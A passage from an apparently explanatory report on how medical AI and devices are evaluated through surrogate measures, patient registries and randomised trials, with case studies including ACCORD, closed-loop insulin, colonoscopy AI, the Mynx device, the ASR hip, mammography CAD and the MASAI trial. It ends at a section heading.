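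CAST was relatively easy to interpret because the effect was large. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 370 patients per group to detect a rise in deaths from 3.5% to 8.3%. If the drugs had raised deaths only to 4%, a trial would have needed about 22,700 per group, and doctors might have kept prescribing them for years.

The ACCORD trial, which involved a smaller effect, tested whether people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease would benefit from lowering their blood sugar to near normal. The surrogate was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, randomly assigned 10,251 patients to a target below 6.0% or a target of 7.0% to 7.9%. Within a year, median HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

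The researchers stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the other. The estimated increase in the rate of death was 22% (95% interval 1% to 46%). Even the trial's main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, would have been a misleading stand-in for survival. It was slightly less common with intensive treatment (352 against 371), a difference that could easily be chance.

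It is still unclear why more people died. NEJM Journal Watch reports that few of the deaths were attributable to severe low blood sugar, although it affected 16.2% of the intensive group and only 5.1% of the standard group. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with two similar trials that found no significant change in deaths. In one of them, ADVANCE, the intensive group also reached a median HbA1c of 6.4%, and 7% fewer people died than in its comparison group. But ADVANCE's patients started at 7.2%, while ACCORD's started at 8.1%. So the same surrogate value can accompany different effects on survival, depending on who the patients are and how they reached that value.

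Blood sugar can still be a useful surrogate for some outcomes, since lowering it clearly reduces eye damage over the long term. In ACCORD, it failed as a surrogate for death in one group of patients under one treatment strategy.

### What happens when a system is tuned to the surrogate

The drugs in CAST stayed the same during the trial, but an adaptive system may keep changing in whatever direction improves its surrogate. These changes can make the surrogate a poor predictor of the late outcome, even if it was a good one at first.

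Suppose the maker of the network's alert model builds many candidate updates and releases the one that leaves the fewest patients with low blood pressure. Some of each candidate's improvement comes from getting sick patients treated sooner, which saves lives. The rest comes from fluid that raises blood pressure without treating the illness. If these two sources vary equally and independently among the candidates, on average half of the released update's advantage over the average candidate comes from each.

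A winner with 40 fewer cases of low blood pressure than the average candidate would therefore have prevented 20 through better treatment and 20 by giving extra fluid. At the risks in the earlier example, preventing the first 20 saves about five lives. If the extra fluid causes more than five deaths, the version the maker picked for its top score is worse for patients than the average candidate.

Later updates are likely to make the balance worse. Once nurses treat nearly every sick patient promptly, there is little left to gain from prompter treatment, but more fluid can still raise blood pressure. The maker's selection process then favours versions that give more fluid. Normal blood pressure also becomes less reassuring, because more of the patients who have it are severely ill. The early data don't show this, and the data on deaths, which would, arrive at least one version later. The general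 problem, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, is often called Goodhart's law.

Tuning a system to improve a surrogate doesn't make the surrogate less reliable if the system's whole effect on the late outcome passes through it. A maker can also reduce the risk by tracking something the system isn't tuned to improve, such as patients' need for oxygen after receiving fluid. Automated insulin dosing and colonoscopy AI both have measures of this kind, and they have been studied far more than most medical AI.

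### Automated insulin dosing

A hybrid closed-loop system, such as the Omnipod 5, uses a sensor's glucose readings to adjust insulin, although the wearer still has to enter doses for meals. Researchers usually judge it by time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A minute below the range lowers this figure as much as a minute above it. But low glucose can make a person lose consciousness within an hour, while high glucose mostly does its damage over years.

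Suppose a wearer spends 60% of the time in range, 38% above it and 2% below it. One version of the software gives more insulin and changes these figures to 70%, 26% and 4%. Another reaches 68% in range and keeps time below range at 2%. A maker that tuned only for time in range would choose the first version, which doubles the time below range.

*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, an August 2026 review of randomised trials in children, found that none recorded more low glucose with automated systems and several recorded less. Severe lows were rare; one six-month trial had four with the automated system and three without it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest increase in severe lows, but the reduction in milder ones is good evidence that the systems don't raise time in range simply by giving too much insulin.

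The German Center for Diabetes Research's *Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) reports on a much larger study of routine care, with 13,922 people aged 2 to 20. About half used a closed-loop system, and the others had a pump and a sensor but controlled the insulin themselves.

| Measure | Closed loop | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 64% | 52% |
| HbA1c | 7.34% | 7.50% |
| Comas from low blood sugar, per 100 patient-years | 0.62 | 0.91 |
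| Ketoacidosis, per 100 patient-years | 1.74 | 0.96 |

Overall, the rate of severe low blood sugar didn't differ significantly between people who used the closed loop and those who didn't. Ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body has too little insulin, was 80% more common with the closed loop. The gap was widest among people whose HbA1c was 8.5% or higher, who had 5.25 cases per 100 patient-years with the closed loop and 1.53 without it.

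This doesn't show that the algorithms cause ketoacidosis, because these patients weren't randomly assigned to their systems. In the children's trials, researchers attributed the cases to failures of the insulin tube or improper use of the device. In *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology*, Graham, Mueller and colleagues (2024) followed users of another closed-loop system and found less ketoacidosis than in historical data. That comparison is weaker than the German one because it had no control group, and some of the researchers worked for the pump's maker.

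Whatever the cause, time in range is a poor way to detect ketoacidosis. If a blocked tube leaves someone above the range for six hours, their time in range for the month falls by less than one percentage point. The trials were also too small to show whether ketoacidosis had become more common. Detecting a rise from 0.96 to 1.74 cases per 100 patient-years takes about 3,500 patient-years in each group. In a six-month trial with 100 people per group, the expected number of cases is less than one in each group.

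For long-term complications, early results may suggest the opposite of the eventual outcome. Lowering blood sugar protects the eyes over many years, but a rapid drop can temporarily worsen existing damage. In a trial of intensive insulin treatment, conducted long before closed-loop systems, 13.1% of patients had this early worsening within 6 to 12 months, compared with 7.6% under conventional treatment. Eye exams limited to the first year would have made the treatment look harmful, even though it prevents blindness in the long term.

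*Early Worsening of Diabetic Retinopathy Following Initiation of Hybrid Closed-Loop/Automated Insulin Delivery* (Anson, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect with closed-loop systems and found eight observational studies with 860 users. Only three had a comparison group, and in those the users' risk ranged from about a third to one and a half times that of the comparison group. Anson and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. There is good reason to expect better glucose control to protect these users' eyes, but no randomised trial of these systems has made eye damage a planned outcome, and many excluded people with advanced eye disease.

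### Adenomas and later cancers

A colonoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It predicts cancer well. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, each extra percentage point is associated with about 3% fewer interval cancers, which are cancers found between colonoscopies. AI assistance raised the rate from 37% to 45% in the 44 randomised trials that Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues used in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*. If the 3% figure applied to that eight-point rise, interval cancers would fall by about a fifth.

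That calculation assumes that a higher adenoma detection rate has the same effect whether a doctor reaches it with or without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* questions this, arguing that the detection rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the bowel. A careful doctor looks behind folds and finds both large and small growths, whereas the software can mark only what the camera already shows, and many of the extra growths it finds are tiny.

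The trials fit that explanation fairly well. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, rose only from 0.12 to 0.13 per colonoscopy, which was not statistically significant. The share of patients with any advanced growth, a broader measure, rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, which was significant. AI may therefore prevent some cancers, but probably fewer than the increase in all adenomas would suggest.

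Bretthauer and colleagues also report a simulation of what would happen to 10,000 people over ten years.

| Outcome per 10,000 people | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People who need follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

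The model's link between adenoma detection and cancer comes from an observational study of doctors. The model therefore assumes that adenoma detection is a valid surrogate for cancer, so its results can't be used as evidence for that assumption. The extra follow-up colonoscopies are much more certain because they result directly from the extra adenomas.

Expert panels that shared an evidence review reached different conclusions. Bretthauer's European panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation to use AI. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that an American panel made no recommendation either way and that a panel for the medical journal *The BMJ* recommended against it. The panels disagreed mostly about how much weight to give a small, uncertain benefit when many people would need extra procedures.

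Some data on actual cancers now exist. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes an American analysis in which the rate of interval cancers was nearly half that of earlier practice. The analysis compared colonoscopies from 2015 to 2019 with those from 2022 to 2025, with more than 1.5 million matched patients in each period (HMP Global Learning Network, *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*), so any other improvement between the two periods would also be credited to AI. People examined in 2025 have also had little time to develop a cancer. The result is encouraging, but the fall is larger than the change in adenoma detection would predict, which suggests that AI isn't the only cause.

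No randomised trial had shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces colorectal cancers or deaths by September 2026, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. If the simulated reduction from 82 to 71 cancers is right, a trial would need to follow about 98,500 people in each group for ten years to detect it. MedPath's *Longterm Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-assisted Colonoscopy on Adenoma Recurrence* describes a Hong Kong group's follow-up of 856 people from an earlier randomised trial, but that study will count new growths after three years, which is another surrogate.

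An update to colonoscopy AI could raise the detection rate by finding more tiny adenomas while finding fewer dangerous ones. The same could happen if doctors came to rely on the software and inspected less carefully, as the Polish study of deskilling suggested they might. Nothing in this evidence shows that colonoscopy AI increases cancer. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* reviewed eight systems separately and notes that each has its own algorithm, so the effect on later cancers could vary between products. A clinic should therefore track advanced adenomas alongside the overall rate, even though they are rarer and take longer to count.

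### The surrogate index

One early measure will often miss part of an effect, so economists developed a way to combine several. Their usual problem was a policy such as job training, whose effect on earnings takes years to appear. The method, called the surrogate index, has three steps:

1. Take past patients whose final outcomes are known, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from several early measures.
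2. Use that model to calculate a predicted outcome for each new patient from the same early measures.
3. Compare the average prediction between patients who had the new treatment and those who didn't.

In the invented network, the early measures might be blood pressure on day 2, kidney function on day 7 and whether the patient went to intensive care. If patients under the old version have an average predicted risk of death of 10.0% and comparable patients under the new version have 10.5%, the estimated harm is half a percentage point. The hospitals would have this estimate a week after the last patient's admission instead of 90 days after.

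The index can also reduce the number of patients needed, because predicted risks vary less than actual deaths. If the early measures explain a quarter of the variation in deaths, detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% takes about 14,500 patients per group, not 57,800. The network admits that many in less than eight weeks, so it could assess a version while the version was still in use. That would be a large advantage over any method that waits for deaths, but it depends on three assumptions:

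- **The early measures together carry the whole effect.** This is Prentice's strictest condition, applied to the set. If a fifth of the harm reaches patients in some other way, the index will understate the harm by a fifth.
- **The early measures predict the outcome as they did in the past.** New treatments or changes in record-keeping can break this link.
- **The groups are comparable.** If the patients under the new version were sicker to begin with, the index will wrongly blame the version. Random assignment solves this problem but does nothing for the other two.

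An update can break the second assumption by itself. Suppose patients who went to intensive care used to have a high risk of death, so each transfer raises the risk that the index predicts. A better alert model gets patients there earlier, when they are less ill. Transfers go up and deaths go down, but the index predicts more deaths. A worse model could leave some patients to die on the ward without a transfer, and the index might underestimate their risk.

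Each update is in effect a new treatment, and as the paper on carotid thickness notes, a marker may meet the criteria for one treatment and fail them for another. A hospital should therefore compare the deaths under each version, once they are known, with what the index predicted. Detecting a death rate half a percentage point above the prediction would take about 22,000 patients, nearly all of the 25,000 admitted under a version. At least one newer version will always be in use by the time this check is done. Cosmetic updates may not need the full check, but a change in when alerts fire or what they recommend probably does.

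The maker also shouldn't use the index to choose between candidate updates. That would turn the index into a target, and some of the top-scoring versions would have improved the early measures without improving the late outcome.

### How rarely device files contain patient outcomes

Researchers can validate a surrogate only if someone has also measured the final outcome, and public files on AI devices almost never include it. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the FDA's decision summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found that only three reported patient outcomes. Even that count may be too high, because the researchers included vital signs as well as survival, and vital signs are often surrogates themselves.

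Most summaries also left out basic facts about the evidence. Almost half didn't state a study design, and of the 368 that did, six reported a randomised trial. Only 24% gave the device's sensitivity. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. A randomised comparison of that size, with 150 patients in each group, would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 10% to about 22%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller rise.

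Lunde also found three such devices, but by counting registered trials rather than using FDA summaries, so the two sets may not be the same products. Of the 34 devices with a linked trial, 28 had accuracy or another surrogate as the main outcome, and three had a process measure such as workflow efficiency. Manufacturers may hold unpublished outcome data, and the FDA may have seen some of it. But a hospital that wants to know whether a device's early measure tracks its patients' survival will usually have to collect the outcomes itself.

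## What patient registries have detected, and how fast

A patient registry is an ongoing database of outcomes from many hospitals, covering every patient who has a given procedure, device or disease. Registries have shown that a device used after heart procedures caused more bleeding than competing devices, that an artificial hip was failing early, and that popular mammography software wasn't helping radiologists. The time from first sale to a clear answer ranged from a few years to seventeen years.

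### How a registry study works

A registry has to include nearly every patient, because hospitals that chose which patients to enter might leave out those who did badly. Australia's joint replacement registry comes close to this because almost all surgeons take part, although participation is voluntary. Theatre staff fill in a form during each operation, and the registry checks the forms against state health records to find missing ones.

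The form identifies the exact device, down to the catalogue number and, if necessary, the manufacturing lot. Some artificial knees have unusually high failure rates only when surgeons implant them without cement. A registry that recorded only the brand name would hide this problem by averaging the results with and without cement.

Next, the registry links each patient to later events. Every month the Australian registry runs a program that matches repeat operations, called revisions, to the original operation on the same joint. Twice a year it obtains dates of death from a national index. The registry counts a revision even if a different surgeon performs it and the first surgeon never hears about it.

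The analyst then has to compare similar patients, and a common method is propensity matching. The analyst uses recorded facts such as age and diabetes to estimate each patient's probability of getting device A instead of device B. A patient who had a 40% probability and got A is then matched with one who had the same probability and got B. This makes the two groups similar on the recorded facts, but they can still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

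Finally, the registry decides in advance what will trigger an alarm. Since 2004 the Australian registry has used an automatic screen, then an analysis by its staff, then a meeting with a panel of surgeons. The screen flags joints whose revision rate is more than twice that of others in the same class. This threshold keeps false alarms down, but a joint with a revision rate 20% higher than others in its class will usually pass.

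### The Mynx closure device

Doctors often open a blocked heart artery by passing a tube through the artery in the groin. The Mynx is a device that seals the hole afterwards. Some doctors already suspected that it caused extra complications, and the FDA helped pay for a study of whether automatic surveillance could show whether it did.

In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (2017), Resnic, Majithia and colleagues monitored 73,124 patients who received a Mynx closure device between January 2011 and September 2013. Their data came from the CathPCI Registry, which covers about 1,800 American hospitals, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Automation speeds clinical safety surveillance* (2017). Every quarter, the registry sent new records to a program called DELTA, which compared Mynx patients with similar patients who had other closure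 devices.

*Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification in the CathPCI DELTA study*, a follow-up by Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, describes how DELTA matched patients. It estimated each patient's probability of getting a Mynx from 15 facts, including age, sex, diabetes, kidney function and whether the procedure was an emergency. It then paired patients whose probabilities were within one percentage point and whose procedures were within six months of each other. DELTA raised an alert if the gap in complications was too large to explain by chance, after correcting for repeated looks at the data.

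| Outcome before leaving hospital | Mynx | Other devices | Relative increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any vascular complication | 1.2% | 0.8% | 59% (42% to 78%) |
| Bleeding at the puncture site | 0.4% | 0.3% | 34% (10% to 62%) |
| Blood transfusion | 1.8% | 1.5% | 23% (13% to 34%) |

The first alert came after three quarterly uploads, and the researchers later confirmed all the alerts in a separate group of 48,992 patients. Nine months is about how long detection should take, given the complication rates and the number of patients. Vanderbilt gives more precise rates of 1.21% and 0.76%. Under the standard formula, a single test needs about 7,600 patients per group to detect that difference, and the registry gained about 6,600 Mynx patients a quarter. DELTA took longer than a single test would because its correction requires much stronger evidence in the early analyses.

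The Mynx was an easy case because it raised the risk of complications by more than half, and those complications appeared before patients went home. DELTA could not have detected a 5% increase in deaths at 90 days with these data, because the registry's records end when the patient leaves hospital. Even with 90-day records, it would have been much slower to detect an increase that small.

Majithia and colleagues repeated the analysis with records going back to July 2009, and the alert came in the third quarter of 2010, a year earlier than in the first analysis. Hospitals used the Mynx on almost 25,000 more of these patients between the two alert dates. The researchers estimate that a recall at the earlier date could have avoided between 952 and 1,035 complications by September 2013. That seems too high, because it is close to the total number of complications that later Mynx patients would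 have had. Most of those patients would presumably have received another device, which also causes some complications. At the measured difference of 0.47 percentage points, a recall would have prevented fewer than 400.

Matching may not have removed every difference between the patients. The registry didn't record exactly where doctors punctured the artery, which affects the risk of bleeding.

The response was much slower than the detection. The first alert concerned patients treated in 2011, but the study wasn't published until January 2017. In an accompanying editorial, two Johns Hopkins doctors urged the FDA to warn physicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Researchers link higher surgical complication rates to FDA-approved vascular-closure device*. Cardinal Health, which sold the Mynx, replied that it had data supporting the safety of its devices. FDA scientists had worked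 on the study, but none of these accounts mentions a warning from the agency, and the Mynx stayed on sale. In 2024 the FDA approved a newer model for closing veins, according to its notice *MYNX CONTROL Venous Vascular Closure Device (VCD) 6F-12F*. Because that is a different use, the approval doesn't settle whether the registry's findings about arteries were correct.

An earlier registry analysis had more effect. Cardiac Interventions Today's *Postmarket surveillance of vascular closure devices* reports that patients given a rival product, VasoSeal, had 2.4 times the odds of bleeding or vascular complications. The maker voluntarily withdrew the product. Majithia and colleagues note that nobody has fully established how to respond to an alert. They suggest agreeing in advance on how much risk calls for action, with a lower threshold for deaths than for less serious harm.

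### The ASR hip

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling the ASR artificial hip in 2003. It had a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup, and surgeons could use the device either to cap the top of the thigh bone (resurfacing) or to replace it. When such a joint loosens or the patient reacts to the metal, a surgeon has to operate again, often years later. Some hips of every design fail, so a surgeon who saw one or two failures had little reason to blame the product.

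Australia's AOA National Joint Replacement Registry noticed the pattern first. Its *Annual Report* (2007), based on operations up to December 2006, listed the resurfacing version among the joints with a higher than expected revision rate. The next report, reproduced on a patients' website as *2008 AOANJRR National Joint Replacement Registry* (2008), listed the resurfacing version again and noted that surgeons were still using it. The registry added the full replacement, the ASR XL, to the list that year.

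DePuy withdrew the ASR hip implant in Australia in December 2009. It recalled the implant worldwide in August 2010, after registries in Britain and New Zealand and several clinical studies had confirmed the problem. By then about 93,000 people had received one. The worldwide recall came three years and eight months after the last operation in the data used for the first warning.

According to *What is happening with hip replacement?*, the registry's early warning significantly reduced use of the ASR hip implant in Australia before the recall. Surgeons could read the registry's report and choose another implant without waiting for the maker or the regulator. A hospital may have less choice about an AI update, particularly if the vendor installs it remotely and stops supporting the old version.

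The registry also compared 12 combinations of ball and cup from several product lines to see whether the fault was specific to the ASR. It found that many of those with large metal balls in metal cups contributed to the high revision rate. After it published this analysis in 2010, Australian use of such joints in full hip replacements fell to 86% below its 2009 peak. The same approach could work for AI products built on one supplier's model, since each product might have too few patients to reveal a fault that is clear in their combined data.

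It wouldn't be quick, however. The extra risk from these hips became evident only after two years, long enough for eight quarterly updates.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The closest precedent for slow harm from medical AI is computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, but in 2001 American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

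Much of the early support for CAD came from laboratory studies of how many cancers it could mark on selected images. These studies didn't show how radiologists would respond to the marks in a busy clinic, where almost all of them are false alarms. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) calculate that even if CAD raised cancer detection by 20%, the most optimistic claim, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found.

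The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium could test computer-aided detection (CAD) in practice because it combines regional mammography registries and links them to cancer registries. If a radiologist clears a mammogram and another hospital diagnoses cancer eight months later, the consortium can link that diagnosis to the mammogram, even if the radiologist never learns of it.

Fenton and colleagues published the consortium's first major study of CAD in 2007, comparing results at 43 facilities, seven of which had adopted it. After adoption, the share of healthy women whom radiologists at those seven correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 women barely changed. Defenders of CAD could reply that the radiologists were still learning to use it and that the mammograms were on film.

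Lehman and colleagues answered both objections with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity (cancers detected) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity (healthy women cleared) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers missed per 1,000 mammograms | 0.76 | 0.62 |

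None of these differences was statistically significant, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results. Radiologists using CAD did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, but no additional invasive cancers.

More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD detected 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Comparing the same people removes differences in skill, and an earlier experiment offers a plausible explanation. It found that radiologists were less likely to act on some visible lesions if the software hadn't marked them. But the comparison of the 107 radiologists was a subgroup analysis, and the software may have been used at clinics with harder cases. Lehman and colleagues also advise caution.

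The missed cancers show that this kind of harm is hard to detect even with a very large registry. If the gap between 0.76 and 0.62 per 1,000 were real, detecting it with 80% power would take about 550,000 mammograms in each group. The study had fewer than a quarter that many without CAD. Lehman and colleagues cite an estimate of 38.8 million mammograms a year in the United States. If the consortium's figures for screening and CAD use applied nationally, the same gap would mean roughly 3,500 extra missed cancers a year. The true number may well be zero, but the data are also consistent with thousands.

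When the 2015 study appeared, CAD had been on the market for 17 years and cost more than $400 million a year. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015) summarises a commentary in which Fenton called on Medicare to stop covering it. Medicare later stopped paying for CAD separately and included it in the price of a mammogram.

CAD's failure to help was detected late because it was visible only in pooled records, and payment drove adoption faster than those records could accumulate. By 2012, radiologists in the consortium used digital images with CAD for 83% of screening mammograms, so a study begun that year would have struggled to find a comparison group. CAD's failure is not evidence against current mammography AI, which is a different technology and is supported by a randomised trial in Sweden.

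### What to record when the software changes

Lehman and colleagues studied CAD as a whole, not each product or version. Their study was enough to judge whether Medicare should pay for CAD, but it couldn't have shown whether a particular update made a product worse. Michael Matheny, who helped develop DELTA, told Vanderbilt that makers may start altering a device within two or three years of launch and can then argue that late findings don't apply to the current product. In the invented hospital network, the maker of the alert model could use that argument after three months.

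To answer it, a registry would need several facts about each patient the software assessed, including those for whom it raised no alert.

| What the registry records | What an analyst can investigate |
|---|---|
| The software version, including any local retraining | Whether outcomes changed after an update |
| The output, and whether anyone saw it | Whether alerts stopped reaching staff |
| What staff did next, and when | Whether staff responded more slowly or less often |

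Guessing the AI's version from the treatment date is risky because hospitals install updates on different dates. Suppose an update raises the death rate from 10% to 10.5%, but the registry lists a quarter of each version's patients under the other version. The measured difference shrinks to 0.25 percentage points, and detecting it takes about four times as many patients.

Records of whether staff saw an alert and acted on it help locate a fault, but they don't provide a fair comparison. A doctor may ignore an alert because the patient looks well, or because the patient is dying and wants no more treatment. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the alert with those whose doctors didn't would mix the effect of the software with the doctors' reasons for following or ignoring it. Comparing everyone assessed by one version with everyone assessed by another is safer, and the detailed records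 can then be used to find out why the results differ.

Most medical devices in the United States already carry a unique device identifier, a code that a registry can store with the patient's record. The entry for *MynxGrip Vascular Closure Device (6F/7F)* in AccessGUDID, the public database of these identifiers, gives the product's maker and model number and shows that it is in commercial distribution.

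The identifier is less useful for adaptive software. American rules require a new one when a change creates a new "version or model", but they let the maker decide how much two products can differ and still count as the same model. A maker could therefore retrain its software every quarter without changing the identifier. Another part of the code can hold a release number, but a program may show this only on its start-up screen or in a menu, and hospital staff are unlikely to copy it into each patient's record. European rules are stricter and require a new identifier when a change to the algorithm alters the device's performance.

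Even a new identifier for every release wouldn't capture local retraining or adjustment to each patient. Software that isn't legally a device doesn't need an identifier. The most practical solution is probably for the program to record the exact model, the time and the output whenever it assesses a patient.

### Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology launched Assess-AI, a registry for imaging AI, in November 2024. According to the College's launch announcement, the registry can collect the software's results along with patient demographics, scan details and information from the radiologist's report. Participating sites can compare their results with other sites'. An interview in Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* cites changes in scanners and imaging procedures as a reason for monitoring imaging AI.

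The American College of Radiology's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026) reports that the College has also published the technical framework for its Assess-AI registry and, with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, approved recommendations for how imaging facilities should use AI. So far the public material mostly describes how Assess-AI works rather than what it has found. In one demonstration, the software company Blackford sent the registry results for brain haemorrhage and fracture detection, but the data were simulated, according to *Blackford partners with the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI Registry*, a company announcement in the Journal of Cyber Policy.

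Checking the software against radiologists' reports is faster than waiting for outcomes, because the reports are ready within hours or days, but it could hide harm from growing reliance on AI. Suppose 1,000 patients have bleeding in the brain and the software flags 900 of them. Radiologists find 90 of the other 100 themselves, and nobody notices the last ten. A registry that treats the reports as correct would count only 990 cases and put the software's sensitivity at 90.9% instead of the true 90%.

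A few years later, the radiologists have come to trust the software and find only 70 of the 100 cases it misses. The number of patients with an unnoticed haemorrhage has tripled from 10 to 30, but the software appears to have improved because the registry now counts only 970 cases and calculates a sensitivity of 92.8%. To detect the rise in unnoticed haemorrhages, the registry would need to link scans to later diagnoses, as the mammography consortium does, or ask independent radiologists to re-read a random sample.

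### Why small effects are harder

Unrecorded differences between patients matter much more when the suspected harm is small. Suppose the registry fails to record some feature that triples a patient's risk, and 10% of comparison patients have it. This feature could explain the whole excess of complications with the Mynx only if almost half of the Mynx patients had it, which is hard to believe when the two groups were matched on 15 other facts. But it could explain a rise in deaths from 10% to 10.5% if just 13% of patients had it instead of 10%. A small change in which patients a hospital admits could easily produce that difference.

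Adding patients doesn't fix this problem, because it only narrows the interval around the same wrong answer. With 100,000 patients, a spurious difference can look very convincing. Missing data can cause similar errors. When a yes-or-no entry was missing, DELTA counted the condition as absent, so hospitals with poor records would seem to have healthier patients than they did.

Registries also need a comparison group of patients who didn't receive the product. The Mynx vascular closure device and the ASR hip implant had competitors, so some patients always received something else. If every hospital in a registry uses the same AI system, analysts can compare hospitals using the new version with hospitals using the old one, but only if some hospitals update later than others. If the maker updates every hospital at once, analysts can only compare results from before and after the update.

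Data collection adds further delay. The Australian registry publishes its annual report each September with data up to the previous December, so its newest operations are already nine months old. The FDA's *Device Pilot Projects* describes a project in which the health system Kaiser Permanente looked for earlier signs of failure in 24,105 patients with new knees. More than 90 days after surgery, 41.5% of them were still taking opioids. Those who took more than small amounts were at least twice as likely to need a revision within a year. Opioid use may therefore identify patients whose knees are failing, but the project didn't show that it can identify a bad brand of knee. Opioid use would need the same validation as any other surrogate measure.

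The FDA has supported this kind of surveillance for years, but funding has been unreliable. The FDA says it asked the coordinating centre NESTcc in 2018 to build an active surveillance system, and that the centre showed DELTA's methods could find signals hidden in synthetic data. The FDA's report on its pilot projects up to October 2019 lists two that ended for lack of funding and support from the registries, including one that would have used DELTA to monitor replacement heart valves. Australia's joint registry is more secure, because legislation passed in 2009 guarantees its funding.

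## What randomised comparisons can settle

A registry comparison can mislead when the patients who received a product differ from the others in ways nobody recorded. Randomisation prevents this by assigning the product at random. The groups then differ only by chance, even in unrecorded ways, and a statistician can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

Randomisation also avoids confounding by treatment, because a trial compares outcomes between groups and doesn't use the predictions. If a warning leads to treatment that saves someone's life, the group with the system has one fewer death.

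Suppose the invented hospital network hides the model's alerts for a randomly chosen holdout group of patients. The difference in death rates between this group and the other patients is the system's effect on mortality. If emergency departments start sending home people with mild pneumonia, the death rate rises in both groups because admitted patients are sicker on average, but the difference barely changes. If a manager cuts the night response team, the difference shrinks because the alerts now help fewer people.

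### The MASAI trial

Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could safely replace most of the second readings. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. After each woman was scanned, the hospital's image system randomly assigned her scan to normal double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara (version 1.7) gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

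The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The trial enrolled 105,934 women from April 2021 to December 2022. The researchers then had to follow the last of them for two years, and allowed six more months for the cancer registry to record every case. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026, four years and nine months after the first woman joined.

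| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. He may be right, but the trial hasn't established a reduction.

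The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that radiologists missed fewer cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. If both groups had had 93, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78%, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Some of those would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early probably helped some women.

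### How much harm MASAI could exclude

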